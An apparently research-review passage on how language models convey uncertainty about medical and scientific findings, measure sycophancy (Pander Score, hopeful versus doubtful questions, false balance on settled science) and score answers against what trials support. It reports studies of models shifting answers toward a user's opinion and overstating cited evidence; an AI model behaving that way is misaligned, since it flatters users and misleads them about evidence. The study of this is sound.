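The study of generics by Peters and colleagues is more informative about human readers. Participants rated how far 18 conclusions from psychology and biomedicine generalise, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher.

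The slightly lower credibility of the hedged conclusions is an average over two kinds of hedge. Four of the six hedged conclusions in each survey used "the study suggests that" and two used "might". The supplement published by Peters and colleagues separates the two, with full counts for the 345 people who chose a wording for a significant, medium-sized treatment effect:

| Wording | People choosing it |
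|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 220 |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 54 |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 41 |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 19 |
| More than one | 11 |

People liked "suggests" because it ties the claim to a single study while still reporting a result. One called it "the right balance between confidence and caution". Another complained that "might" is so guarded that "it avoids stating anything at all". That complaint is fair for this finding, since a significant, medium-sized effect is more than a possibility, but it would be unfair for an untested treatment. Although people disliked "might", twice as many chose it as chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 never chose "might", and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message".

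Some participants thought "suggests" implied a smaller effect or weaker statistics than the study had. The past tense can also mislead. One person noted that "was effective" could mean the treatment no longer works, and laypeople read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Making models summarise in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, might therefore do little to stop the public from overgeneralising.

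### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

In research on human communicators, admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, which is relevant to any developer who worries that users will stop trusting a model that does the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

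*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that covered contested topics such as immigration and included one on the BBC News website. Prior beliefs affected how much people trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, conclude from earlier studies that a vague phrase such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" can cause more distrust than a range, though the effect is fairly small. A model that writes "1.2 to 1.8 points" is therefore likely to be more informative and slightly more trusted than one that writes "roughly 1.5 points, though this is uncertain".

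*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found the source less credible when half of the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. So a model that writes "experts disagree" when the experts agree that the evidence is weak misreports the situation and makes the science look less trustworthy.

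Admitting doubt early can also protect trust later. Gretton and Mastroianni cite an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Trust fell less among those whose original message had mentioned uncertainty.

Developers can't rely on users to notice when a hedge is missing. In *Lost Before Translation (2026)*, participants read texts about artificial sweeteners before and after a long chain of retelling by language models. The chain appears to have made the hedged text more assertive, a form of certainty distortion. Participants found the retold version more credible and its level of confidence more appropriate, but they had no way of knowing how much confidence the evidence justified. If developers train models on ratings from such readers, the ratings will probably favour dropping hedges.

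### Doubt in the right place

Trust is useful only if it goes to the right claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which GPT-4.1 tries to pick out a piece from a person's description. The 210 participants, divided into five groups, read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. Four groups could not see the board. The fifth could, and the table omits it. Only 36% of the model's moves were correct.

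| What the participants read | Accepted wrong moves (%) | Accepted correct moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78 | 79 |
| The same, plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 57 | 79 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36 | 74 |
| Description, plus hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 50 | 60 |

In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real system could do. The last row is the realistic case, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct moves. People accepted those moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description. A badly placed hedge can therefore do harm, although this comparison rests on few moves and Poelitz and colleagues did not test it for significance.

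The precise description in the second row expressed no doubt, and participants thought the model sounded just as confident as before. But they could now compare the piece it had chosen with the one the person had asked for, and this accounted for about half of the total drop in accepted errors. The equivalent for a research summary would be to state who took part in the study and what it measured. A reader could then see that a trial in teenagers might not apply to a six-year-old, even if the summary contained no hedges.

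More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw the uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

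Shading words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays made them less confident in their own answers, and scores for each step also made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. No display reliably improved accuracy. The displays looked very different, so the level of detail may not explain their different effects. But none of them told people why the model was uncertain, so a reader who saw a score of 40% would not know what to look up.

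### Naming the limit

Gretton and Mastroianni distinguish hedging that acknowledges a limitation, such as a small sample, from hedging with words such as "might" and "could". In one study they review, students who read news articles about cancer research rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when the scientists discussed the limitations of their work. A repeat in shopping malls found the benefit only for journalists. Hedging words often made no difference to trust. Colloquial ones such as "sort of" left a worse impression of the writer, but only among people who scored lower on scientific reasoning.

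For a model's answer, the more important difference is in what the reader learns. Suppose a model adds one of these sentences to its account of the dulaglutide trial:

> These findings should be interpreted with caution, and more research is needed.

> Everyone took the drug after week 26, so the trial can't show how large any later benefit was.

The first sentence could follow almost any study. It makes the whole answer sound less certain, including the well-supported result for the first 26 weeks. The second names a specific limit that a reader can check against the paper. It casts doubt only on claims about later benefit and leaves the 26-week result at full strength. A quick way to test any hedge is to ask whether it would fit equally well in a summary of a different study.

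Language models seem prone to what Bakhshi (2026) calls "performed" hesitancy, meaning phrases that sound humble without identifying any source of doubt, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" and "It depends on how one defines causation". *Saying More Than They Know* compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. The models used such phrases about once every nine sentences and the people about once every 17.

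These figures are only suggestive. The instructions told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced empty hedging, but it could just as easily have encouraged it. Bakhshi also did not check the automatic labels against human coders. The "genuine" category includes any "may" or "might" that expresses possibility, so a model could score well on it by adding those words to claims that don't need them.

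A bare "may" can be informative to readers who know the GRADE scale, where "may improve" means that the evidence is of low certainty. Most people who ask a chatbot about a drug don't know the scale, so the model also has to tell them why the certainty is low, for example because the only two trials were small.

A model that lists six specific, true limitations before it mentions the finding also hides it, about as much as one that writes "might" in every sentence. In one German study, readers saw a scientist call an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance", and they trusted that scientist less than one who did not hedge. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the hedge was too strong. The limits worth naming are the ones that would change what the reader concludes or does, and they belong after the result, next to the claim they affect.

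## Answers that move with the user's opinion

Suppose two people ask a model about the dulaglutide trial. One has a teenage daughter with diabetes and asks, "This works well for teenagers, doesn't it?" The other distrusts drug companies and asks, "This doesn't really do much for teenagers, does it?" The trial supports the same answer to both questions. But a model could tell the first person about the fall in blood sugar and omit the 26-week limit, then tell the second about the stomach complaints and the lack of weight loss. Every sentence in both answers could be true, and the two people could still end up believing opposite things.

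Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward the user's apparent opinion when the user has given no new evidence. It can produce an optimistic or a pessimistic extrapolation from the same study, depending on what the user seems to believe. Making a model more cautious in general wouldn't fix this, because it might improve the answer a hopeful parent gets but would worsen the one a sceptic gets.

### Hopeful and doubtful questions

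*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the abstracts of trials from 368 Cochrane reviews, along with a hopeful question ("Does X work for Y?") or a doubtful one ("Does X not work for Y?"). A model judge recorded whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers also asked the hopeful question twice as a baseline.

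The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the question was the same and 72.0% when one question was hopeful and the other doubtful. Opposite wording therefore added about four disagreements per hundred pairs to the 24 that occurred anyway. The gap was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in conversations where the user later mentioned a friend's experience and then asked for reassurance ("that's safe right?") or confirmation of a fear ("that's dangerous right?").

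These figures don't show which way the answers moved. The baseline also repeated only the hopeful question, so if models answer "How ineffective is X?" less consistently in general, that would lower agreement too. Still, the models were given the relevant trials, and the effect could be larger for a user who relies on a model to find them.

A model can also mislead by choosing true examples that fit what the user already believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each round, participants gave their best guess and a chatbot showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more confident, although that sequence fits both rules.

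Among people who used default GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second. More people dropped out of the random group, which makes the exact figures less reliable, but the difference is very large.

Batista and Griffiths also show why this would happen even to a perfectly rational user. Let *h* be a hypothesis, *d*₀ what the user has seen so far, and *d*₁ the chatbot's next example. If the chatbot draws *d*₁ from the user's hypothesis and not from the world, then on average

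E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The new examples are ones the user already expects, so across many users they bring beliefs no closer to the truth. But each user becomes more confident in one hypothesis because the examples keep fitting it. The user's only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample. A model could have the same effect if it answers a hopeful question with three favourable trials, even if all three are real.

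### When a model should change its answer

If the sceptic had pasted in the trial's week-52 results, the model ought to have used them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure this separately from giving in to pressure:

- *Unsupported yielding*: the model's first answer is right, the user disagrees without offering any new information, and the model switches to a wrong answer.
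- *Rational updating*: the model's first answer is wrong, the user supplies relevant evidence, and the model corrects itself.

Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when the same note began with "I think". It is reasonable to give a user's claim somewhat less weight, because the user may misremember a source. But a patient who accurately describes a trial could then have more trouble correcting a model than someone who pastes in the text.

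These definitions depend on which answer is true. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that it is better to judge a change of answer by whether the support available at the time warranted it. By that standard, a model may be acting sensibly when it gives up a correct answer because a good textbook contradicts it. Giving up a wrong answer because the user sounded annoyed is unwarranted, even if the new answer is correct.

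### How the Pander Score works

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model reverses its answer. Answers about research often shift less, for example from "may help" to "probably helps". *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures these smaller shifts in four steps.

1. They wrote 349 propositions in seven areas, including nutrition and health, natural science, history and politics. Two models then wrote about 32 realistic prompts for each, some from users who seemed to believe the proposition, some from doubters and some from neutral users.
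2. Two model judges rated how strongly the writer of each prompt seemed to believe the proposition, from 0 to 1.
3. Eighteen models answered the prompts, and the same judges rated how much support each answer expressed. To make this concrete, the judges imagined someone who sincerely gave that answer, and estimated what that person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true.
4. The researchers dropped ratings where the judges differed by more than 0.2. They also dropped prompts that introduced substantial new evidence, which would have justified a change.

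They then fitted a line for each proposition:

log-odds(answer) = α + β × log-odds(user) + error

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The intercept α is included because a model should support some propositions more than others, whoever is asking. The slope β is how far the answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves by one unit. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, weighted toward propositions with more usable prompts.

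As an example, take the claim that a supplement shortens colds. A hopeful user sounds 80% sure of it and a doubtful user sounds 20% sure. The model's answers to them express 60% and 40% support. The slope is

β = [ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6)] / [ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8)] = 0.81 / 2.77 ≈ 0.29

This gives a score of 29, meaning the answer moved 29% as far as the user's opinion. The same slope looks smaller in percentage points when the model is nearly certain. If its answer to a neutral user expressed 95% support, the hopeful and doubtful users would get about 97% and 93%. These movements are equal in log-odds because justifying each one takes equally strong evidence.

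### The August 2026 results

The table gives scores for one recent model from each of the eight developers. The last two columns cover only the propositions about nutrition and health, the area closest to the medical findings discussed so far.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions | Health, conversation | Health, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 | +32 | +74 |
| Inkling | +18 | +45 | +21 | +52 |
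| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 | +18 | +67 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 | +11 | +35 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 | +1 | +12 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 | −2 | +1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 | −6 | +17 |

GLM-5.2's conversational score is close to the one in the worked example, so on an evenly balanced question it would express about 60% support to the hopeful user and 40% to the doubtful one. Its score for instructions would give 73% and 27%.

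Claude Fable 5's score of +1 is indistinguishable from zero, but it averages over areas whose scores ranged from −8 for contested social science to +17 for moral claims. A negative score means the answer moved away from the user's opinion, so a hopeful user got a more doubtful answer than a sceptic did. This is also a mistake, because the user's opinion still changes what the model says about the evidence. Each area has only about 50 propositions, so small differences between areas may be due to chance.

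All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation. In conversation, the user usually asks whether a claim is true, while a user giving an instruction takes the claim for granted and asks for work based on it. To correct the claim, a model has to notice it, decide that it matters and raise a problem the user did not ask about. One user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 wrote the sign with the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 replaced the number with the range that meta-analyses support.

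Going along with a premise is sometimes fine, as when a student asks for debate talking points in favour of school uniforms. Botas and colleagues therefore included only prompts where two judges were at least 90% certain that the truth mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report justifying a patient's discharge. The instruction scores are still harder to interpret, because a sign or report written for someone else partly expresses that person's view, and the judges may count some of it as the model's own.

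*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar effect with false statements adapted from exam questions. Most of the seven models objected less often when a student or professor asked for reading material on the statement than when someone asked directly whether it was true. They pushed back in 65.3% of answers to the reading requests. In 29.4% of those answers, they mixed criticism with praise or agreement. An experiment with 300 people suggests that such mixed messages may fail to correct a false belief. As with the reporting gap, a model can judge a statement correctly when asked and still not convey that judgement in an ordinary answer.

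### Checks on the judges

The Pander Score depends on reliable ratings from the judges, so Botas and colleagues tested whether those ratings follow the rules of probability. For 40 claims, they had the judges rate the same answers against both the claim and its negation. The two ratings should add up to 1, and their sum was off by 0.029 on average. Random ratings would be off by about 0.33.

Another test used 20 sets of three claims in which each claim implies the next, such as US economic growth above 5%, above 3% and above 1%. An answer can't support growth above 5% more strongly than growth above 1%. The judges' typical ratings followed this order in all 20 sets, as did 95.1% of their ratings of individual answers.

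A judge that always read mild support as strong support could pass both checks, so the judges' ratings must also be compared with people's. Their correlation with the median human rating was 0.77 for answers and 0.83 for prompts. Many of the human raters seem to have skimmed the texts, and the researchers had to discard a large share of the human ratings.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of their scores. Replacing the judges did not reverse any clear difference between two models, but instruction scores were 6 to 34 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge than with Gemini 3 Flash. It is safe to conclude that GLM-5.2 defers to users more than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but not that its answers move exactly 28% as far as the user's opinion.

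### Scepticism about settled science

People often worry that a sceptical user will push a model into false balance, where it presents a well-established finding and its rejection as equally credible. Presenting both sides is right when the evidence is divided, but the evidence isn't divided on whether human activity is warming the climate.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B change their answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution depending on the user's opinion. Cheon kept the question the same but made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon then measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge it, or treat the two sides as equals.

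None of the models resorted to false balance with sceptical users. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and Mistral's hardly changed. The models' answers barely changed when the user sounded concerned about the climate, so the models were reacting to scepticism in particular. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the answer to the sceptic as asserting the consensus more strongly in 63.6% of them.

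Llama's answers therefore shifted away from the user's opinion. Stating a consensus more plainly to someone who doubts it can be helpful, but claiming more certainty than the evidence supports would be wrong. Counting phrases can't distinguish the two.

When users asserted climate myths, Llama's use of consensus language rose by 0.133 as they became more sceptical. When they asserted vaccine myths, it fell by 0.050, so the most sceptical users got the weakest corrections. Qwen responded to scepticism about vaccine facts much as it did to scepticism about climate facts, which suggests the weakness is specific to Llama.

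Llama's answers also changed over longer conversations. Over five increasingly sceptical turns about climate change, the assertiveness score for its statements of fact fell by 0.38 and the score for its corrections of myths rose by 0.50, while its average score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54. A user who keeps expressing doubt could get firm corrections of specific myths alongside increasingly vague statements of the basic facts. Cheon's test used only a modest number of items, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

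These models are old and small, and Cheon does not claim that larger ones behave the same way. The main measures are also lexical, and a list of phrases can miss a firm correction in unusual wording. It is also hard to know whether a reader would notice a change of 0.050. The vaccine result is a good reason to test current models on the same myths, but weak evidence about how those models would respond.

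### Adopting whatever the prompt claims

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate agreeable answers highly, so post-training teaches models to agree. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user, and that sycophancy is partly a side effect of in-context updating, a model's general tendency to revise its answers in response to information in the prompt.

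In one experiment, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) received multiple-choice questions that they could already answer correctly, along with a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the sentence cited an expert or a textbook than when it gave the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often if the prompt said it had been right more often in the past. An unsupported claim from the user still influenced the models more than one from a friend or stranger.

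The most direct test used prompts in which the user and another source endorsed different wrong answers. For example, a prompt might say that a university professor gives one answer and that the user believes another. The researchers also swapped the two answers, so that neither side always had the more tempting one. When the models changed their answers, they usually sided with the more credible source, often by a wide margin. A tendency to please the user should, on its own, have produced the opposite result.

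The models followed the user's opinion about as often when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models agree to win a particular reader's approval. Human approval may still have played a part, because rewards for agreement during post-training could have created a habit that persists whoever is reading.

If the same tendency produces both sycophancy and useful corrections, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that the models had answered incorrectly, along with a suggestion of the right answer. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, adopting 21% of the user's suggestions across both kinds of question, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it was also much less responsive to suggestions from a credible source, adopting 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Part of the difference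 may be justified if Opus 5 was more confident in its answers to begin with.

Experiments on smaller models support a link between sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, and a similar set in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these weights to zero made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities mostly intact, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

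Ma and colleagues found that training can have the same drawback. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions reduced its rate of yielding by 33 points, but also reduced its rate of rational updating by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 42 points and raised rational updating by 10.

A sentence like "I read a study showing that this works" is particularly risky because it expresses a hope and also claims that evidence exists. The model may give that claim a lot of weight without knowing whether the study is real. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models resisted false statements less when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. A model that can't check the study can still say what the result would imply if the user has described it correctly.

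### A stable answer can still be wrong

A model that told every user that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people would have a slope of zero on that claim, and so would a model that told every user the drug has no lasting value. Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs can do well on their test and may also ignore good new evidence.

A model's answers may even be stable because the model barely encodes the user's opinion. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral, the model whose answers had barely changed. After five sceptical turns, however, Mistral asserted the consensus more strongly than at the start.

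A better test would change the opinion and the evidence separately. If the user goes from hopeful to doubtful but the trial doesn't change, the answer's account of the trial should stay the same. If the user stays hopeful but the confidence interval widens to include no effect, the answer should become less certain. A model could pass both parts and still misjudge how strong the evidence is, so testers should also check its answers against the trial.

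## Scoring an answer against what the evidence supports

To check an answer against a trial, testers have to decide what the trial supports and then score how well the answer matches it. Most existing automatic measures for comparing a text with its source only penalise claims that the source doesn't support. A test for both kinds of extrapolation also has to penalise answers that leave out or deny what the evidence establishes.

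### Splitting a text into claims

Most faithfulness measures split a text into short claims and check each one against the source. FActScore, a widely used measure from 2023, is the share of those claims that the source supports. Other measures check whole sentences. *Faithful by Design* used a small model to estimate the probability that a trial's record implied each sentence of a summary, and the score was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.

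Neither method is designed to detect when a summary leaves out a limit on a finding. Suppose a summary says that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in people aged 10 to 17. A program might split this into three claims: the drug beat placebo, the trial lasted 26 weeks, and the participants were aged 10 to 17. The trial supports all three, so the summary scores 1. A summary that says only that the drug beat placebo also scores 1, because the trial supports its one claim.

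Some newer systems are designed to keep each claim together with its limits. The splitting prompt in *LOOMSUM* (2026) instructs the model to preserve hedging and "the stated strength of causal or explanatory relations". *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to the fact they limit. *SciLens* (2026) checks claims with words such as "all" and "only" strictly, because one counterexample refutes them, but judges claims with "usually" by the overall trend. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until the missing conditions are considered.

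Splitting itself seems to work fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, manually checked 120 passages and found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the problems changed the affected passages' scores by only 0.07 on average.

### Dropped limits, stronger verbs and missing facts

Published tests of these measures mostly check whether they detect factual errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and made four increasingly inaccurate versions of each. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changed from July to August 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies escaped Spanish rule. Measures that split answers into claims tracked the decline in accuracy better than model judges did. But a measure that catches a wrong date could still accept "lowers"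 where the evidence supports only "may lower".

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give more worrying examples in *Provenance Before Prose*. One summary reported the opposite of a trial's result but received a FActScore of 1.00 because it reused numbers from the source. Another correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 but scored 0.00. Across 30 trials, one of seven ways of writing summaries had the lowest FActScore, 0.552, although human readers found no reversed results in its summaries. The other six scored 0.770 or more but reversed between 5.6% and 14.3% of the results whose direction was clear. A measure that misses reversals needs a direct test before anyone relies on it to detect a missing time limit.

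Models do better when told what to look for. Belem and colleagues' judge, for example, was told to compare how certain two texts sounded. Missing information is harder for models to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of notes, one of which contained a single error. Guessing would identify the flawed note half the time. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

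Rewording the prompt didn't solve this. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but the two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Someone scoring answers about a known trial has an advantage, because they can write and check the list in advance.

Checking an answer only against the source can also penalise a writer for adding correct background that the source lacks. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human and model summaries using four split-and-check measures. On science news, where writers explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the source. Their scores recovered once the checks included outside knowledge. A scorer should therefore check extra claims against other evidence before penalising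 them.

### Claims with good citations can still be too strong

A report can cite a real source for every conclusion and still ignore the evidence that complicates it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". For each conclusion in a report, their SmoothScore method searches all the documents the report cites. One model collects passages that support the conclusion, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. After grouping the passages by topic, a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

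One report concluded that combining three ways of saving computation "ensures" that very large models stay fast. The sources showed that each method could help in some settings, but nobody had tested them together. The conclusion scored 3, the level at which Singha Roy and colleagues consider a claim materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3 or more. The range was 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. This disagreement seems unlikely to explain the large difference between Gemini and the GPT models.

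SmoothScore measures whether claims are too strong, so a model could improve its score by leaving out conclusions worth stating. When Sonnet 5 received the full text of its cited documents and instructions to match its claims to the evidence, its share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. The new reports were longer but contained about 10% fewer conclusions. Dropping some may have been right, but SmoothScore doesn't show whether any were worth keeping.

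### Ordering claims from weaker to stronger

Li suggests treating a claim as a combination of four parts:

*C* = Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*)

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *s* is the strength of the assertion, *b* is its boundary (the population or conditions it covers), and *m* is the degree of commitment, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". One of Li's examples is a set of leukaemia drug candidates from Google's Co-Scientist system. Laboratory tests support the claim that selected candidates worked against certain cell lines. "Co-Scientist discovered new treatments" overstates the results, while "Co-Scientist proposed some candidates" leaves them out. Annotators might struggle to separate *s* from *m* because Li's examples of both include "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated".

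Li writes *C*₁ ⪯ *C*₂ when *C*₁ is no stronger than *C*₂. Adding "may" to a claim about dulaglutide makes it weaker, so that pair is easy to rank. This pair is not:

- Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks.
- Dulaglutide may control blood sugar better than placebo for a full year.

The first claim is firmer, and the second covers a longer time. Neither implies the other, and the trial supports both. The ordering of claims by strength is therefore a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. The evidence can support several "strongest" claims, and the defensible core is then a list of them.

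A narrower claim isn't always a weaker one. The trial's average result covers people aged 10 to 17, but few participants were under 12, so "Dulaglutide works in 10- and 11-year-olds" has less support than the claim about the whole group. Li assumes that evidence for a claim also supports every weaker version of it. A scorer who treated the narrower claim as weaker would therefore wrongly accept it.

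To correct a claim, Li considers every version that is no stronger than the original and keeps the strongest ones the evidence supports:

Cal(*C*, *E*) = the strongest claims in {*C*′ : *C*′ ⪯ *C* and evidence *E* supports *C*′}

If the evidence supports none of the substantive versions, the only claim left is the "bottom" one, that someone proposed the idea.

This procedure can weaken a claim but never strengthen it, so an answer that understates a result comes back unchanged. Li's measure of overclaiming has the same gap:

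debt = max(0, support the claim needs − support the evidence gives)

The weakest claim and a precise statement of what the evidence shows both have a debt of zero, because neither goes beyond the evidence. Debt alone therefore can't detect understatement. To catch it, a scorer has to start from the strongest claims the evidence supports and check whether the answer includes them.

### A worked example

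This scoring exercise is invented, although the core claims come from the dulaglutide trial.

| Type | Claim |
|---|---|
| Core | In people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks |
| Core | The difference in glycated haemoglobin was about 1 to 1.5 percentage points |
| Core | Dulaglutide had no detectable effect on BMI over 26 weeks |
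| Core | The size of any benefit after week 26 is uncertain, because everyone then took the drug |
| Optimistic | Dulaglutide is safe for young people |
| Optimistic | The benefit lasts for years |
| Pessimistic | The trial did not show that dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people |
| Pessimistic | Dulaglutide has no lasting value for young people |

Suppose four models describe the trial:

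- *Precise:* "In people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks. Glycated haemoglobin ended up about 1 to 1.5 points lower, with no detectable effect on BMI. Everyone took the drug after that, so the size of any later benefit is uncertain."
- *Sweeping:* "In people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks. It is safe, and the benefit lasts for years."
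- *Dismissive:* "Dulaglutide had no detectable effect on BMI over 26 weeks. The trial did not show that it controls blood sugar in young people, and it has no lasting value for them."
- *Empty:* "More research is needed."

Let *k* be the number of core claims in an answer, *o* the number of optimistic claims and *p* the number of pessimistic ones. A simple score is

score = *k*/4 − *w*ₒ(*o*/2) − *w*ₚ(*p*/2)

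where the weights *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ are both 1 for now. The penalty-only score leaves out *k*/4. The last column gives the F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the answer's claims that belong to the core and *R* is the share of the core that the answer covers.

| Answer | Core | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Penalty only | With coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
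| Sweeping | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.29 |
| Dismissive | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.29 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty-only score gives "more research is needed" the same score as the precise answer. Training on it would not reward a model for reporting the trial's findings, and every extra claim could bring a penalty. When coverage is added, the precise answer scores clearly higher.

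F1 also rewards coverage, but it ranks the two misleading answers above the empty one. That ranking seems wrong for someone choosing a treatment, who would be better off with no answer than with a false assurance of safety. It might be acceptable for a researcher who will check every claim.

Jung and colleagues use a version of F1 that multiplies *P* by 1 minus the share of claims the reference contradicts. The trial contradicts the first pessimistic claim, but it neither supports nor contradicts the second one or the two optimistic ones. The dismissive answer would therefore drop to 0.24 while the sweeping one stayed at 0.29. A rule that appears neutral can thus penalize pessimistic errors more than optimistic ones.

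The scorer also needs a rule for hedges and limits. In *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026), limited scope doesn't make a conclusion weak if the wording stays within that scope and the evidence supports it directly. By this rule, the first core claim should be worded firmly even though it covers only 26 weeks. An answer should lose some credit if it changes the claim to "may have controlled blood sugar" or omits the 26 weeks.

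### When experts disagree about the core

Jung and colleagues had two doctors judge whether Cochrane reviews supported facts from models' answers, and whether the answers covered facts from the reviews. The doctors agreed on 69% of the support labels and 83% of the coverage labels. A third doctor settled the disagreements, so each fact has a single label that doesn't show whether the first two disagreed.

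Suppose three of five experts think a claim belongs in the core. A majority vote would treat the claim as if all five had agreed. Keeping the individual votes would let the scorer give it 60% of the usual credit. This is fairer to a model that leaves out a disputed claim, but only if the experts really disagree. Careless labelling also splits the votes, so the experts should record their reasons.

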